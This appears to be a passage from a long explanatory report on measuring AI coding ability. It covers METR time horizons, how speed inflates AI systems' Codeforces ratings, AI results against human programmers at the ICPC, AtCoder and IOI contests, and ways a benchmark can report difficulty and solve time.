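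Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which used thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on tasks from the labour market. It found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically useful tasks. Human time is therefore a poor substitute for a measure of difficulty on such tasks, though, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, a useful measure could still exist.

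A short time horizon in one field does not by itself show that AI systems fail there because the tasks are long. In 2025, METR estimated that time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks. For OSWorld, one of the benchmarks behind this estimate, METR had only overall scores, so it had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer (a slope of 0.6). The result therefore can't show whether longer tasks were harder. OSWorld's creators had found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of a set of 550 failed attempts. A system that can't click the right button may fail a one-minute task for the same reason as a ten-minute task.

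### Running time and the length of reasoning

Researchers can easily record an AI system's own time on every run, but it is a poor substitute for human time because it depends heavily on the system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer benchmark of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations of running time. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The newer model scored higher in about half the time, although the time a person would need for the tasks had not changed.

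These averages cover the whole benchmark, so they don't show whether either system spends longer on the tasks that take people longer, or on the ones that are difficult for it.

The length of a model's reasoning, meaning the text it writes while working towards an answer, has much the same weakness. A model might write several pages about the token puzzle, trying one sequence of moves after another, and then a short program. For the car park problem, it might write a brief plan and then several hundred lines of code. The puzzle looks bigger if we count only the reasoning, but the car park problem may look bigger if we count all the text. Two models can also write very different amounts on the same problem because their developers trained them differently.

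Censoring also affects these measures. METR stops each run at a limit on time and tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), so looking only at successful runs would leave out some of the longest reasoning. METR checks whether the limit was high enough.

For one model in a fixed set-up, reasoning length may still help rank problems. To show that it tracks human solve time rather than difficulty, researchers would need to run the same test as for contest problems.

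### How much the horizons depend on the analysis

METR's equation can give odd results when a capable system fails a few very easy tasks. In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better.

The fitted curve gives failure on a very easy task a probability close to zero. When such failures occur, the fit lowers *b*, which flattens the curve and makes them more probable. A flatter curve also predicts more success on very long tasks, so the 50% horizon increases. Once Barry removed the early failures, the curve could be steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

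Barry tried a range of other curves, and the reasonable ones changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most of the alternatives stayed within METR's published intervals. Using the same slope for all AI systems predicted held-out results best, as Nguyen and Fithian later found too. Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, often a factor of two in each direction. For example, leaving out the tasks that METR has made public reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because of the system's high scores on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are probably genuine.

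Errors in the human times are harder to deal with. Barry estimates that 80% of individual people's times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of estimates made without a timed attempt are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to be ones whose length was overestimated, so the horizons of the most capable systems are probably too high. Barry added more noise to the task lengths, then extended the resulting trend backwards to guess what the horizons would be with no noise. This suggested that the leading systems' horizons should be about 30% lower, but he could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

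Survivor bias works in the other direction. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR makes a similar correction for some of the other benchmarks it examined by including the time spent on failed attempts, like the firm in the earlier example. It doesn't do this for its own tasks, where many failures had little to do with the task itself.

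ErnestScribbler also allowed for uncertainty in every human time, which widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because if every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every system's horizon doubles and the growth from one system to the next stays the same.

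An error that grows with task length would not cancel out like this. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled contractors, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, which would make later systems' horizons too low. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data. Until METR provides it, the doubling time is better supported than any single horizon, but only for tasks like METR's.

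### What a longer horizon means

Some critics accept that better systems get longer horizons but doubt that the horizons measure how much better those systems are. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), argues that benchmark results may only rank AI systems. A small difference in score could reflect a huge difference in what the systems can do, or the reverse. If so, we can't tell from benchmark data alone whether, for example, progress is speeding up.

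Human time is supposed to avoid this problem, because an hour is the same unit for every task. The flat stretch shows that it only partly does. A doubling from 4 to 8 minutes and a doubling from 4 to 8 hours look the same on METR's chart, yet the first requires much less improvement. Nguyen and Fithian expect that similar flat or steep stretches could appear among tasks longer than those in the current set. Lewis's objection is therefore a good reason to be cautious about the shape of the trend, but a less convincing reason to ignore the trend, since tasks that take hours do seem to need considerably more ability than tasks that take minutes.

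People fail long tasks too, so one could define a system's horizon as the task length at which it is as likely to succeed as a person, instead of the length at which it succeeds half the time. If the system's success rate falls with length no faster than people's does, this horizon can be enormous or even infinite. A commenter in the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* thought that the AI slope, the rate at which success falls with length, had basically caught up with the human slope by Claude 4.5, but also called the trend in slopes noisy and preferred to extrapolate the ordinary time horizon. A ratio of two uncertain slopes is a poor basis for a forecast, and METR's payment scheme probably made people's success on long tasks look worse than it was.

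Most of the public argument concerns what the horizon implies about jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR itself says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't check. Its human times come from people new to the work. It also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. AI agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study, and their success dropped substantially in later work that judged the result as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

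Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap by comparing OpenAI's and Google's own 80% horizons for internal work with horizons that he derives from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. For the same models, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best systems on 1 September 2026, he estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central figure of about 12 minutes. He also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

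This seriously challenges the use of METR's chart to forecast when AI will do months of research unaided. It challenges METR's measurements less, because the long horizons in the comparison were converted from another index and the companies' internal work is very different from METR's tasks. Naam lists this use of the index among the objections he has received, along with the possibility that some of the companies' tasks were impossible.

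Impossible tasks could greatly shorten a system's 80% horizon. If nobody could complete a tenth of the tasks given to the earlier system with a 60-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6, it would have to solve 89% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would fall from 12 minutes to about 5, while its 50% horizon would fall only from 60 minutes to 46. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, it could not reach 80% at any length. A comparison at 50% would therefore better test whether the gap comes from the length of real work or from a share of tasks that fail regardless of length.

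METR's November update added tasks that may be hard for AI systems mainly for reasons other than how long they take people. According to Newsroom America, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have made rapid progress in coding and mathematics partly because a program can check the answers during training. It is much harder to check automatically a judgement about whether an evaluation is worth running. Contest problems have an automatic judge and a complete statement, so an AI system's results on them probably overstate how well it would do on less clearly defined work that takes people just as long.

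## Does answering quickly inflate an AI system's contest rating?

Answering quickly can raise an AI system's contest rating, because Codeforces gives more points for faster solutions in its standard rounds. A model that writes a program in minutes may therefore finish above people who can solve harder problems than it can. The system's speed doesn't affect its time horizon, which is based on how long people take.

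### From a place in the standings to a rating

To get a rating comparable with people's, evaluators run a model on the problems of a past contest, calculate its score and find where it would have placed. They then calculate its *performance rating*, the rating that place implies, and average the results of several contests. *Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this calculation for a system of four cooperating AI agents, following the method of CodeElo, a 2025 benchmark by Quan, Yang and colleagues.

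If the system would have come in at place *m*, its performance rating is the value of *r* at which the expected number of people ahead of it is *m* − 1:

Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − Rᵢ)/400)) = m − 1

Here *Rᵢ* is person *i*'s rating before the contest, and each term is the chance that this person beats a contestant rated *r*. chenmark and yj12 used the same sum to rate problems, but with the number of solvers in place of the number of people ahead. In the earlier example of 100 contestants rated 1600 and 100 rated 2000, a system has a performance rating of 2000 if 59 people finish ahead of it, and 2200 if 27 do.

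A model's rating from a single contest is unreliable. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) averages over 51 rounds and reports that one of its models had a performance rating above 2600 in one round and below 1000 in another, where it solved no problems.

Evaluators also have to decide how many attempts to allow. CodeElo allowed eight submissions per problem. *Nemotron-Cascade* also makes eight attempts, but deducts points for the wrong ones. If *k* of *N* attempts are correct and they come in random order, the expected number of wrong attempts before the first correct one is (*N* − *k*)/(*k* + 1). With two correct out of eight, the expected number is two, which means a 100-point penalty in a standard round. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a similar method on 40 rounds.

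The remaining choice is the submission time, which evaluators can record if the model works against a real contest clock but must otherwise assume. *When Elo Lies* (2026), a study of hidden biases in these ratings, notes that this time affects the rank.

### The value of a fast answer

Suppose a model and a person solve the same four problems in a two-hour round without a rejected submission, and each problem loses 1/250 of its starting points per minute, as in MikeMirzayanov's rules:

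| Starting points | Model's minute | Model's points | Person's minute | Person's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 498 | 3 | 494 |
| 1000 | 2 | 992 | 10 | 960 |
| 1500 | 3 | 1482 | 25 | 1350 |
| 2000 | 4 | 1968 | 55 | 1560 |
| Total | | 4940 | | 4364 |

The model finishes 576 points ahead because of speed alone. But if the person also solves a 2500-point problem at minute 100, they gain 1500 points and finish with 5864, which is 924 more than the model.

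The model's speed can make up for a problem it doesn't solve when the human competitor is slow and makes mistakes. A person who solves all five problems, at minutes 8, 25, 50, 85 and 119, earns 5214 points, but six rejected submissions would reduce this to 4914, just below the model's total.

Speed alone can't double the score for a given set of problems, because a problem solved in the last minute of a round still earns about 52% of its starting points if there were no rejected submissions.

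### raoxj's argument

In September 2024, OpenAI published ratings from simulated Codeforces contests, with GPT-4o at 808 and a version of its o1 model with extra training in programming at 1807. OpenAI's short description, quoted by the Codeforces user sberens, said that the evaluations closely matched competition rules and allowed ten submissions. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), also from OpenAI, describes simulated Div. 1 contests from December 2023 and 2024, all held after the models' training data ended. It gives o1 itself a rating of 1673.

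OpenAI reported a rating of 2727 for its o3 model in December 2024. *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* (raoxj, 2024) argued that a model could reach that rating without being able to solve problems rated anywhere near 2700. People usually solve a problem at their own level in the second half of a contest, when it is worth far fewer points. A model that can solve a problem at all may solve it almost immediately, so it can get the same score by solving fewer or easier problems.

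To test this, raoxj found the score of the contestant whose performance rating was closest to 2727 in each of eight recent rounds. Next, raoxj calculated which problems a model would have to solve to reach that score if it solved them in order of difficulty, each within the first minute and on the first attempt. The last problem usually brought the total above the target, so raoxj calculated how often the model would have to solve it to reach the target on average. In a second calculation, raoxj assumed one rejected submission per problem.

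Seven of the rounds had difficulty ratings. The numbers in brackets, which are not raoxj's, are the ratings (rounded to the nearest ten) at which the Elo formula gives a contestant the required chance of solving the last problem.

| Round | Rating of the last problem | Chance needed, no rejections | Chance needed, one rejection per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 990 (Div. 1) | 2100 | 82.8% (2370) | 92.8% (2540) |
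| Round 989 (Div. 1 + 2) | 2500 | 50.1% (2500) | 65.1% (2610) |
| CodeTon Round 9 | 2200 | 71.7% (2360) | 82.7% (2470) |
| Round 985 (Div. 1 + 2) | 2500 | 43.3% (2450) | 53.3% (2520) |
| Global Round 27 | 2500 | 29.6% (2350) | 43.0% (2450) |
| Round 980 (Div. 1) | 2400 | 68.6% (2540) | 78.8% (2630) |
| Round 975 (Div. 1) | 2200 | 74.7% (2390) | 88.0% (2550) |

The ratings in brackets average about 2420 without rejections and 2540 with them, so instant answers would add roughly 300 points without rejections and 190 with them. These figures are rough because each uses only one problem per round and, as raoxj notes, a problem's difficulty rating depends partly on its position in the round.

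The percentages can also represent shares of the last problem's points rather than chances of solving it. If the model always solves that problem but takes longer, it has to finish by minute 43 of a two-hour round to earn 82.8% of the points. In three of the rounds it needs less than 52% of the points, so a solution in the last minute would be enough if it had no rejections.

This is good evidence that fast answers could raise a rating by hundreds of points, but it doesn't show that they raised o3's. raoxj had only OpenAI's brief description and had to guess the submission times. If OpenAI instead gave o3 a typical human solver's score on each problem, its 2727 rating would include no bonus for instant answers.

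A commenter on the post by sberens made a similar estimate for AtCoder. OpenAI's o1-mini had solved two problems from a beginner contest, the harder one rated 1500. The commenter thought its performance rating could have been 2400 if it had also solved the four easier problems quickly enough. Other users objected to converting this into a Codeforces rating of about 2500, because AtCoder's beginner contests consist mostly of standard problems.

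Answering quickly does little for the rating of a model that solves almost no problems. chromate00, the main author of Codeforces Round 1000 (Div. 2), reported that o1 would have scored 498 points there, which implied a rating of 911. A 500-point problem is worth 498 points after one minute. The testers had been looking for problems that o1 failed, so the round was not a fair sample. A commenter then got o1 to solve four of the problems, including two of the later ones. By the commenter's estimate, solving the first three problems gave a performance rating of about 1500, and solving the first five gave more than 2200. Solving two more problems can therefore raise a rating by more than the whole speed bonus in raoxj's calculation.

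### Speed as an ability

Speed is a real ability, and it affects people's ratings too. A contestant who solves moderately hard problems very quickly can have the same rating as a slower one who solves harder problems. A model's speed should therefore count when estimating how it would place in a contest. But a performance rating of 2727 does not mean that the model has an even chance of solving a problem rated 2727.

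Comparing models with people is also less straightforward because a model's speed depends on how much computing power its developer uses. Suppose a model needs 20 minutes for each of the four problems in the example. If it worked on them one after another, it would submit at minutes 20, 40, 60 and 80 and earn 3800 points. Four copies working at the same time would all submit at minute 20 and earn 4600. The model solves the same four problems either way, but it gains 800 points by a method that a person competing alone can't use.

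### Counting speed only in ties

Li and colleagues limit the effect of speed without removing it. Their system works in one session within the contest's official time limit, and a program accepted after the contest ends counts as a failure. The system can revise a program up to eight times before abandoning it. The published settings include no cap on submissions to the official judge, but rejected submissions add to the penalty.

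Li and colleagues rank contestants by the number of problems solved, then by penalty, and break any remaining ties by the time of the last accepted submission. Under this rule, speed can't make up for an unsolved problem. The Div. 2 and combined rounds they chose are scored differently. According to djm03178, such rounds rank people by points, so a hard problem counts for more than an easy one, whereas Li and colleagues count both the same.

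Even when speed only breaks ties, it can raise a system's rating substantially. In the field of 200 contestants, suppose 27 people solve more problems than the system and another 32 solve the same number. Being faster than all 32, rather than slower than all of them, moves the system from 60th place to 28th and raises its performance rating from 2000 to 2200.

Near the top of the standings, a single place can change a system's performance rating by more than 100 points. Against 500 people rated 2000, a system has a performance rating of about 2960 if two people finish ahead of it and about 3080 if one does. If it comes first, the equation has no finite solution, because the expected number of people ahead is never exactly zero. Li and colleagues search for the rating only within a range, giving −500 to 5000 as an example. One first place recorded as 5000 would raise the average of 12 contests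 from 2800 to about 2980.

They report averages of 3000 or more over 12 rounds for their system with each of three language models. The choice of rounds is also a problem. The paper describes rounds 952 to 963 as later than the models' training data, but raoxj was already analysing rounds 975 to 990 in December 2024. The models, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, came out more than a year after that. Their training data may have included the published solutions, which would help them solve more problems and solve them faster.

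### Ratings from solved and unsolved problems

The most direct way to remove the speed bonus is to calculate the rating without the contest standings. Zheng and colleagues do this by fitting a model's rating to the judge's verdicts, so a program counts the same whether it took one minute or one hour to write.

*OpenDeepThink* (2026) applies this method to a system that generates many candidate programs, compares them and submits the best. To rate the model without this selection, it generates 20 programs for each of 73 Codeforces problems and counts how many the judge accepts. To rate the full system, it records whether the judge accepts the one program submitted for each problem. The fit starts by assuming that the rating is probably around 3100, with a standard deviation of 500. With 73 problems, this assumption has little effect unless the model solves nearly all or nearly none of them.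 The uncertainty interval comes from fitting the rating again to each of 1,000 random samples of the problems. It accounts for the choice of problems but not for errors in their difficulty ratings.

Human speed still affects an AI system's contest rating through those difficulty ratings. In the earlier example, having only an hour left added 322 points to the rating of the 80-minute problem. A model that solves it gets credit for those points, although they come from people running out of time. This matters most for long, routine problems like the car park problem.

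Fitting a rating to verdicts removes the direct reward for speed, but it doesn't reproduce the conditions that people faced, so it can also underrate a model. A person may submit a wrong program, correct it and still count as a solver in the data behind the difficulty rating. If the model gets only one submission, the same mistake counts as a failure.

### Measuring the size of the effect

To measure how much speed adds, researchers could change only a model's submission times, keeping its solved problems and rejected submissions fixed. They would calculate its performance rating once with the actual times and once with the median time at which people solved each problem. The difference would be the effect of answering faster than a typical solver. Both times should be counted from the start of the round, even though this includes time spent on other problems, because the points depend on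 when in the round a solution is submitted.

Running the model against a real contest clock, as Li and colleagues did, would provide its solve times, and Codeforces already records those of human contestants. The comparison should use each round's scoring rule, since a rule that counts speed only in ties would miss part of the effect. It should also cover many rounds, because when many people in a round solve the same problems, a few minutes can move a contestant hundreds of places.

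raoxj did part of this work by calculating what a model would need if it answered instantly. The estimates of 190 to 300 points apply to that extreme case and to performance ratings near 2700. A model that takes half an hour over its hardest problems would gain less, and one that takes longer than people do would lose points.

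## Where do AI systems now stand against human programmers?

The best AI systems now finish ahead of people in programming contests even without a speed bonus. In 2026 they solved problems that none of the world's strongest contestants solved in the time allowed. They do less well at work that an experienced colleague, rather than an automatic judge, has to approve, and the reasons for this are less clear.

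### The gap in 2025

In the first half of 2025, AI systems lagged behind strong contestants mainly in the difficulty of the problems they could solve. Zheng and colleagues found that the best model on LiveCodeBench Pro, working without external tools, solved 53% of medium problems on its first attempt and none of the hard ones (rated above 3000). Olympiad medallists reviewed the failed programs line by line and concluded that models did well when a problem required a lot of careful code, and badly when it depended on a subtle observation or on telling many cases apart. The token puzzle is the kind of problem these models would have missed. The car park problem is harder to classify, because most of its code is routine but its thirty rules also create many cases.

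*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) is a set of 235 problems from the ICPC World Finals and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The best model, o4-mini-high, solved 25% of the ICPC problems and 6% of the IOI problems on the first attempt. With five attempts at each problem, it solved 44% and 15%.

GPT-5, which came out that August, did much better. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 403 problems from 72 olympiad contests. GPT-5 came first, fully solving 63% of the problems and outscoring about 82% of the human contestants on average. It would have won a gold medal in half of the contests. These scores are more generous than pass@1 because each model wrote eight programs per problem and only the best one counted. In a later summary for general readers, the researchers report that models struggle most when a problem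 needs a clever new plan, especially one that breaks the task into many connected parts.

### Contests won by AI systems

The ICPC World Finals in September 2025 had 12 problems. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that Google's system solved ten of them, eight within 45 minutes. That result would have placed it second among the 139 teams.

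One of the ten was Problem C, which no human team solved. The task was to set each duct in a network to open, closed or partly open so that liquid fills every reservoir as soon as possible. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority. A standard technique finds the best duct settings for any fixed priorities, so the program only has to search for the priorities that restrict the flow most. The possible values form a bowl with a single lowest point, which a program can find by repeatedly narrowing the range. This is the kind of insight that Zheng and colleagues had found missing a few months earlier.

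OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems within the five hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The blogger Willison (2025) adds that GPT-5 solved 11 of them and an experimental model solved the remaining one, and that the system could run code but had no internet access.

Humans kept a narrow lead that year in a different kind of contest, the heuristic division of AtCoder's World Tour Finals. Contestants in this division spend many hours improving a program for one open-ended task, and better solutions score higher, whereas problems in the algorithm division have exact answers. In the 2025 heuristic final, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, beat OpenAI's system after ten hours. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the winning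 margin as about 9.5%. Heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reports that the system came second, ahead of the other ten finalists. OpenAI did not yet have a model good enough for the algorithm division.

Before the next finals, an agent built by the Japanese company Sakana AI won a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people. In July 2026, OpenAI won both divisions of the World Tour Finals. The heuristic final set a single problem over two days, and the organisers had chosen one they thought would favour people. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) quotes Dębiak as saying the system "completely demolished" its human competitors. He guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

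His guess is more informative than the difference in points, because a heuristic score has no fixed relation to effort. A 9.5% lead could represent ten minutes of extra work on one problem and a week on another.

### The 2026 algorithm final

The algorithm final had five problems, whose points AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes how the system did on each:

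| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | The 12 human finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Solved quickly | At least one solved it |
| B | 900 | Solved quickly | At least one solved it |
| C | 1500 | Solved quickly | Nobody solved it |
| D | 2500 | Solved after about three hours | At least one solved it |
| E | 2500 | Solved last | Nobody solved it |

The system scored 8,300 points and the best human finalist scored 4,300. Since nobody else solved problems C or E, that finalist must have solved A, B and D. AtCoder ranks contestants by points and uses time only to break ties, so the system's speed did not decide the result.

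This result is stronger than it looks from the score alone because of the kind of problems involved. According to Dębiak, AtCoder's algorithm finals are known for problems that take a lot of thought but are fairly easy to implement. That makes them similar to the token puzzle, the kind of problem on which models were weakest in 2025. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the company's systems could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

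Problems D and E also show that the system still takes longer when a problem requires difficult ideas. In OpenAI's tests on earlier contests, it had usually solved everything in under an hour, but this time D and E were still unsolved after two hours and several attempts. Dębiak said that AI used to either find a solution quickly or get nowhere, and had now moved past that stage.

The table is also some evidence that different problems can be hard for people and AI systems. Problem C was worth fewer points than D, and the system solved it quickly, but no finalist solved it. Problem D took the system about three hours, although the human runner-up solved it. Twelve finalists are too few to establish that the order of difficulty differs, and some may have skipped C to work on D. But if such reversals are common, a problem's difficulty rating for people will be a poor guide to how well a current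 system does on it.

### What many attempts add

At the IOI in August 2026, a system built by NVIDIA researchers scored 535.4 points out of 600. The highest score among the nearly 400 human contestants was 498.27, by Xu Qiwen of China, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers ran the system during the contest, before the problems were public. The system had no internet access and the same limits as the contestants on time and submissions (50 per problem). The IOI did not supervise the run, so the result is unofficial.

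The system worked in five rounds. In each of the first four, it wrote up to 200 programs per problem and submitted ten that differed from one another. The judge reported how many points each program had earned on each part of the problem, and the model used these scores to write the next batch. In the last round it wrote up to 1,000 programs and again submitted ten, bringing the total to as many as 1,800 programs per problem. The system ran on up to 760 processors over two five-hour sessions, or at most 7,600 processor-hours.

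The people it beat did not have most of these resources. Contestants can also submit 50 times and see the points for each part, but no contestant can write 200 programs and choose ten. Ficek and colleagues therefore describe the result as comparing whole systems under the same time and submission limits, but not with equal resources.

Their tests on the previous year's IOI show how much the repeated attempts matter. With one program per problem, a general version of the same model scored 304 points, well short of the gold medal threshold of 438.3. After five rounds of ten submissions, it scored 502. This also helps explain why models that looked weak on benchmarks in 2025 could be part of systems that won contests that year.

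The lead over the best human contestant is also less secure than the lead at AtCoder. After the 2026 contest, Ficek and colleagues ran a standard version of the system five more times on the same problems. Its scores ranged from 495 to 545.8, so in at least one run it would have finished just behind Xu.

Models have also improved when they get only one attempt. Ficek and colleagues tested ten models on LiveCodeBench Pro, and the best, an open model called GLM-5.2, solved 83.8% of the problems, writing one program for each. This score can't be compared directly with the 2025 results because it combines all difficulty levels. If hard problems made up no more than 16% of the set, a model could score 83.8% without solving any of them.

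### Ordinary practice problems

AI models now solve so many of LeetCode's practice problems that they leave little to measure. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 99 of the problems, 33 from each of the site's three difficulty levels, in seven programming languages. Each model had one attempt per problem in each language, and 12 of the 13 succeeded in more than 90% of their attempts. Even if all of those 12 models' failures were on hard problems, each model would still have succeeded in more than 70% of its attempts at those.

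The models were also fast, averaging about 16 seconds per program, as calculated from the total writing time that Rua and colleagues report. A person would need about 23 minutes on average, or around 85 times as long, going by Thomas Kwa's rough figures for the three levels. However, Kwa's figures are for other problems. These 99 problems have also been public for some time, so the models may have seen solutions in training.

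Pass rates now differ little among most of these models, so Rua and colleagues rank them by how efficient their correct programs are. GPT-6 Astra's programs run fastest on the LeetCode problems, and the slowest model's programs take about 1.6 times as long. The comparison includes no programs written by people, so it doesn't show whether human code would be faster.

### Finding the idea and writing the code

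A failed program doesn't show whether the model lacked the idea or made a mistake in the code. Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, separated the two by giving models the official explanation of the solution, written by the problem's author or a tester. They used 83 problems from seven contests that the major contest sites do not host, which makes it less likely that the models had seen the answers. For each problem, each model wrote one program with the explanation and one without it.

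GPT-5 solved 67.5% of the problems by itself and 83.1% with the explanation. The table converts the percentages to numbers of problems, which Hadhoud and colleagues divided into thirds by how many human teams had solved them:

| Problems | Solved without explanation | Solved with explanation | Still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 26 | 24 | 25 | 1 |
| Middle 28 | 21 | 26 | 2 |
| Hardest 29 | 11 | 18 | 11 |
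| All 83 | 56 | 69 | 14 |

Giving GPT-5 an explanation of how to solve each problem reduced its failures from 27 to 14. Finding the idea was therefore the obstacle in about half of its failures, and in most of those on medium-difficulty problems. On the hardest problems, more than half of the failures remained even with the explanation.

For weaker models, finding the idea was a smaller part of the difficulty. Across all 19 models in the study, the average share of problems solved rose from 23.2% to 37.7%, so about four fifths of the failures remained. Asking a model to write its own explanation before the code made almost no difference on average, and GPT-5 solved one more problem that way.

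This may not contradict Zheng and colleagues' finding that models were good at implementation, partly because the two studies measure different things. A model can be better at code than at ideas and still make mistakes when a difficult algorithm needs intricate code. An official explanation also leaves out details that an experienced contestant could fill in, so some of the remaining failures may be failures of reasoning. The models also had no chance to test or correct their programs. In the experiment by Tabassum and colleagues, up to three revisions more than doubled the number of problems that GPT-5 solved, so it might also have solved some of the 14 if it had been able to revise its programs.

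Finding the idea and coding it correctly were probably both hard for systems of GPT-5's generation when they had a single attempt. The 2026 contests suggest that finding the idea has become much easier, because that was almost the entire difficulty of the problems in the AtCoder finals. The contests don't show how often a current model would write faulty code from a correct idea, since the systems could submit again after a mistake.

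### Work that a person has to approve

Even when a change to a software project passes the automatic tests, the maintainer still has to decide whether it fits the rest of the code and is worth keeping. In October 2026, Cognition, a company that makes coding tools, launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades AI-written changes by whether a maintainer would merge them. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November, it reported that the model scored 49.1%, the highest of those compared.

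Epoch AI, a research group, moved further from contest conditions by testing models on tasks from its own staff's work, with staff grading the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre.

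How large this gap looks depends on the scoring. Fable 5.2 scores 82% with partial credit, but zero when a task counts only if the work can be used without changes. An employer who has to finish the work may care most about how long that takes an employee, which neither score measures.

### Length, missing context or judgement

These tasks differ from contest problems in several ways: they may take people longer, they may depend on unwritten knowledge, and a person judges the result.

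Length alone is the least convincing explanation. The AtCoder heuristic final lasted two days, and Dębiak guessed that people would have needed several more to catch up with the system. METR's latest estimates put the time horizon of leading systems at about a working week. But both results come mainly from tasks with a clear measure of success. Length could matter more when a system gets no feedback on its mistakes, because an early one can then affect everything that follows.

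A score such as 49.1% doesn't show why a system fails. Suppose a maintainer checks ten separate things in each change, and a system gets each one right 93% of the time. It would get all ten right in 48% of changes, and would fail more often on longer changes with more to check. Another system might always succeed in half of the projects and always fail in the other half, where the maintainers have unwritten preferences. It would score 50%, nearly the same as the first system, but it would need more information, while the first would need to make fewer mistakes.

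Missing context holds people back, as it did the outside contractors who worked on METR's repository. Only two of their four solutions were fully ready to merge. A skilled newcomer might therefore score below 100% on FrontierCode, so the model's score of 49.1% doesn't by itself measure how far it is behind such a person.

The data centre result fits this explanation too. Contractors also come from outside the organisation, so a model that matches a contractor but not an employee may lack what the employee knows. Alternatively, Epoch AI may expect better work from its employees regardless of what they know.

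The most direct evidence of poor judgement comes from Epoch AI's research tasks. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. More time would not obviously help with that last failure, because the better work already existed and the models only had to recognise it. More context might help if the models didn't know what Epoch AI values in research.

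Relying on a first attempt may be connected to the absence of a judge. NVIDIA's system gained about 200 points on the 2025 IOI problems by submitting programs and learning from the results. A model writing a research report gets no such feedback unless a person provides it or the model can reliably criticise its own work. AI systems' strength in contests may therefore depend partly on feedback that other work doesn't offer.

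To separate the three explanations, researchers would need to vary one factor at a time. They could give a system the same tasks with and without detailed notes from the maintainer, have both automatic tests and the maintainer mark every result, and compare tasks that take experienced people different lengths of time. If the notes raised the score, missing context would be part of the problem. If the maintainer rejected many changes that passed the tests, even when the system had the notes, the system would probably be falling short on judgement. Skilled newcomers would have to attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, because some apparent weaknesses of AI may be difficulties that anyone new to the work would have.

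## How should a coding benchmark report difficulty and solve time?

A coding benchmark should report results separately for easy and hard problems and for problems that take a short or long time to solve, and it should include human results for each group. An invented example shows how much information is lost when a benchmark reports only a single number.

### Two systems with the same score

Suppose a benchmark has 200 problems, split equally into short and easy, short and hard, long and easy, and long and hard. Short problems take people about 15 minutes and long ones about four hours. Given enough time, most people solve the easy problems and fail the hard ones. The token puzzle would count as short and hard, and the car park problem as long and easy.

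| Group | System A solves | System B solves |
|---|---|---|
| Short, easy | 48 | 49 |
| Short, hard | 30 | 41 |
| Long, easy | 46 | 34 |
| Long, hard | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 140 | 140 |

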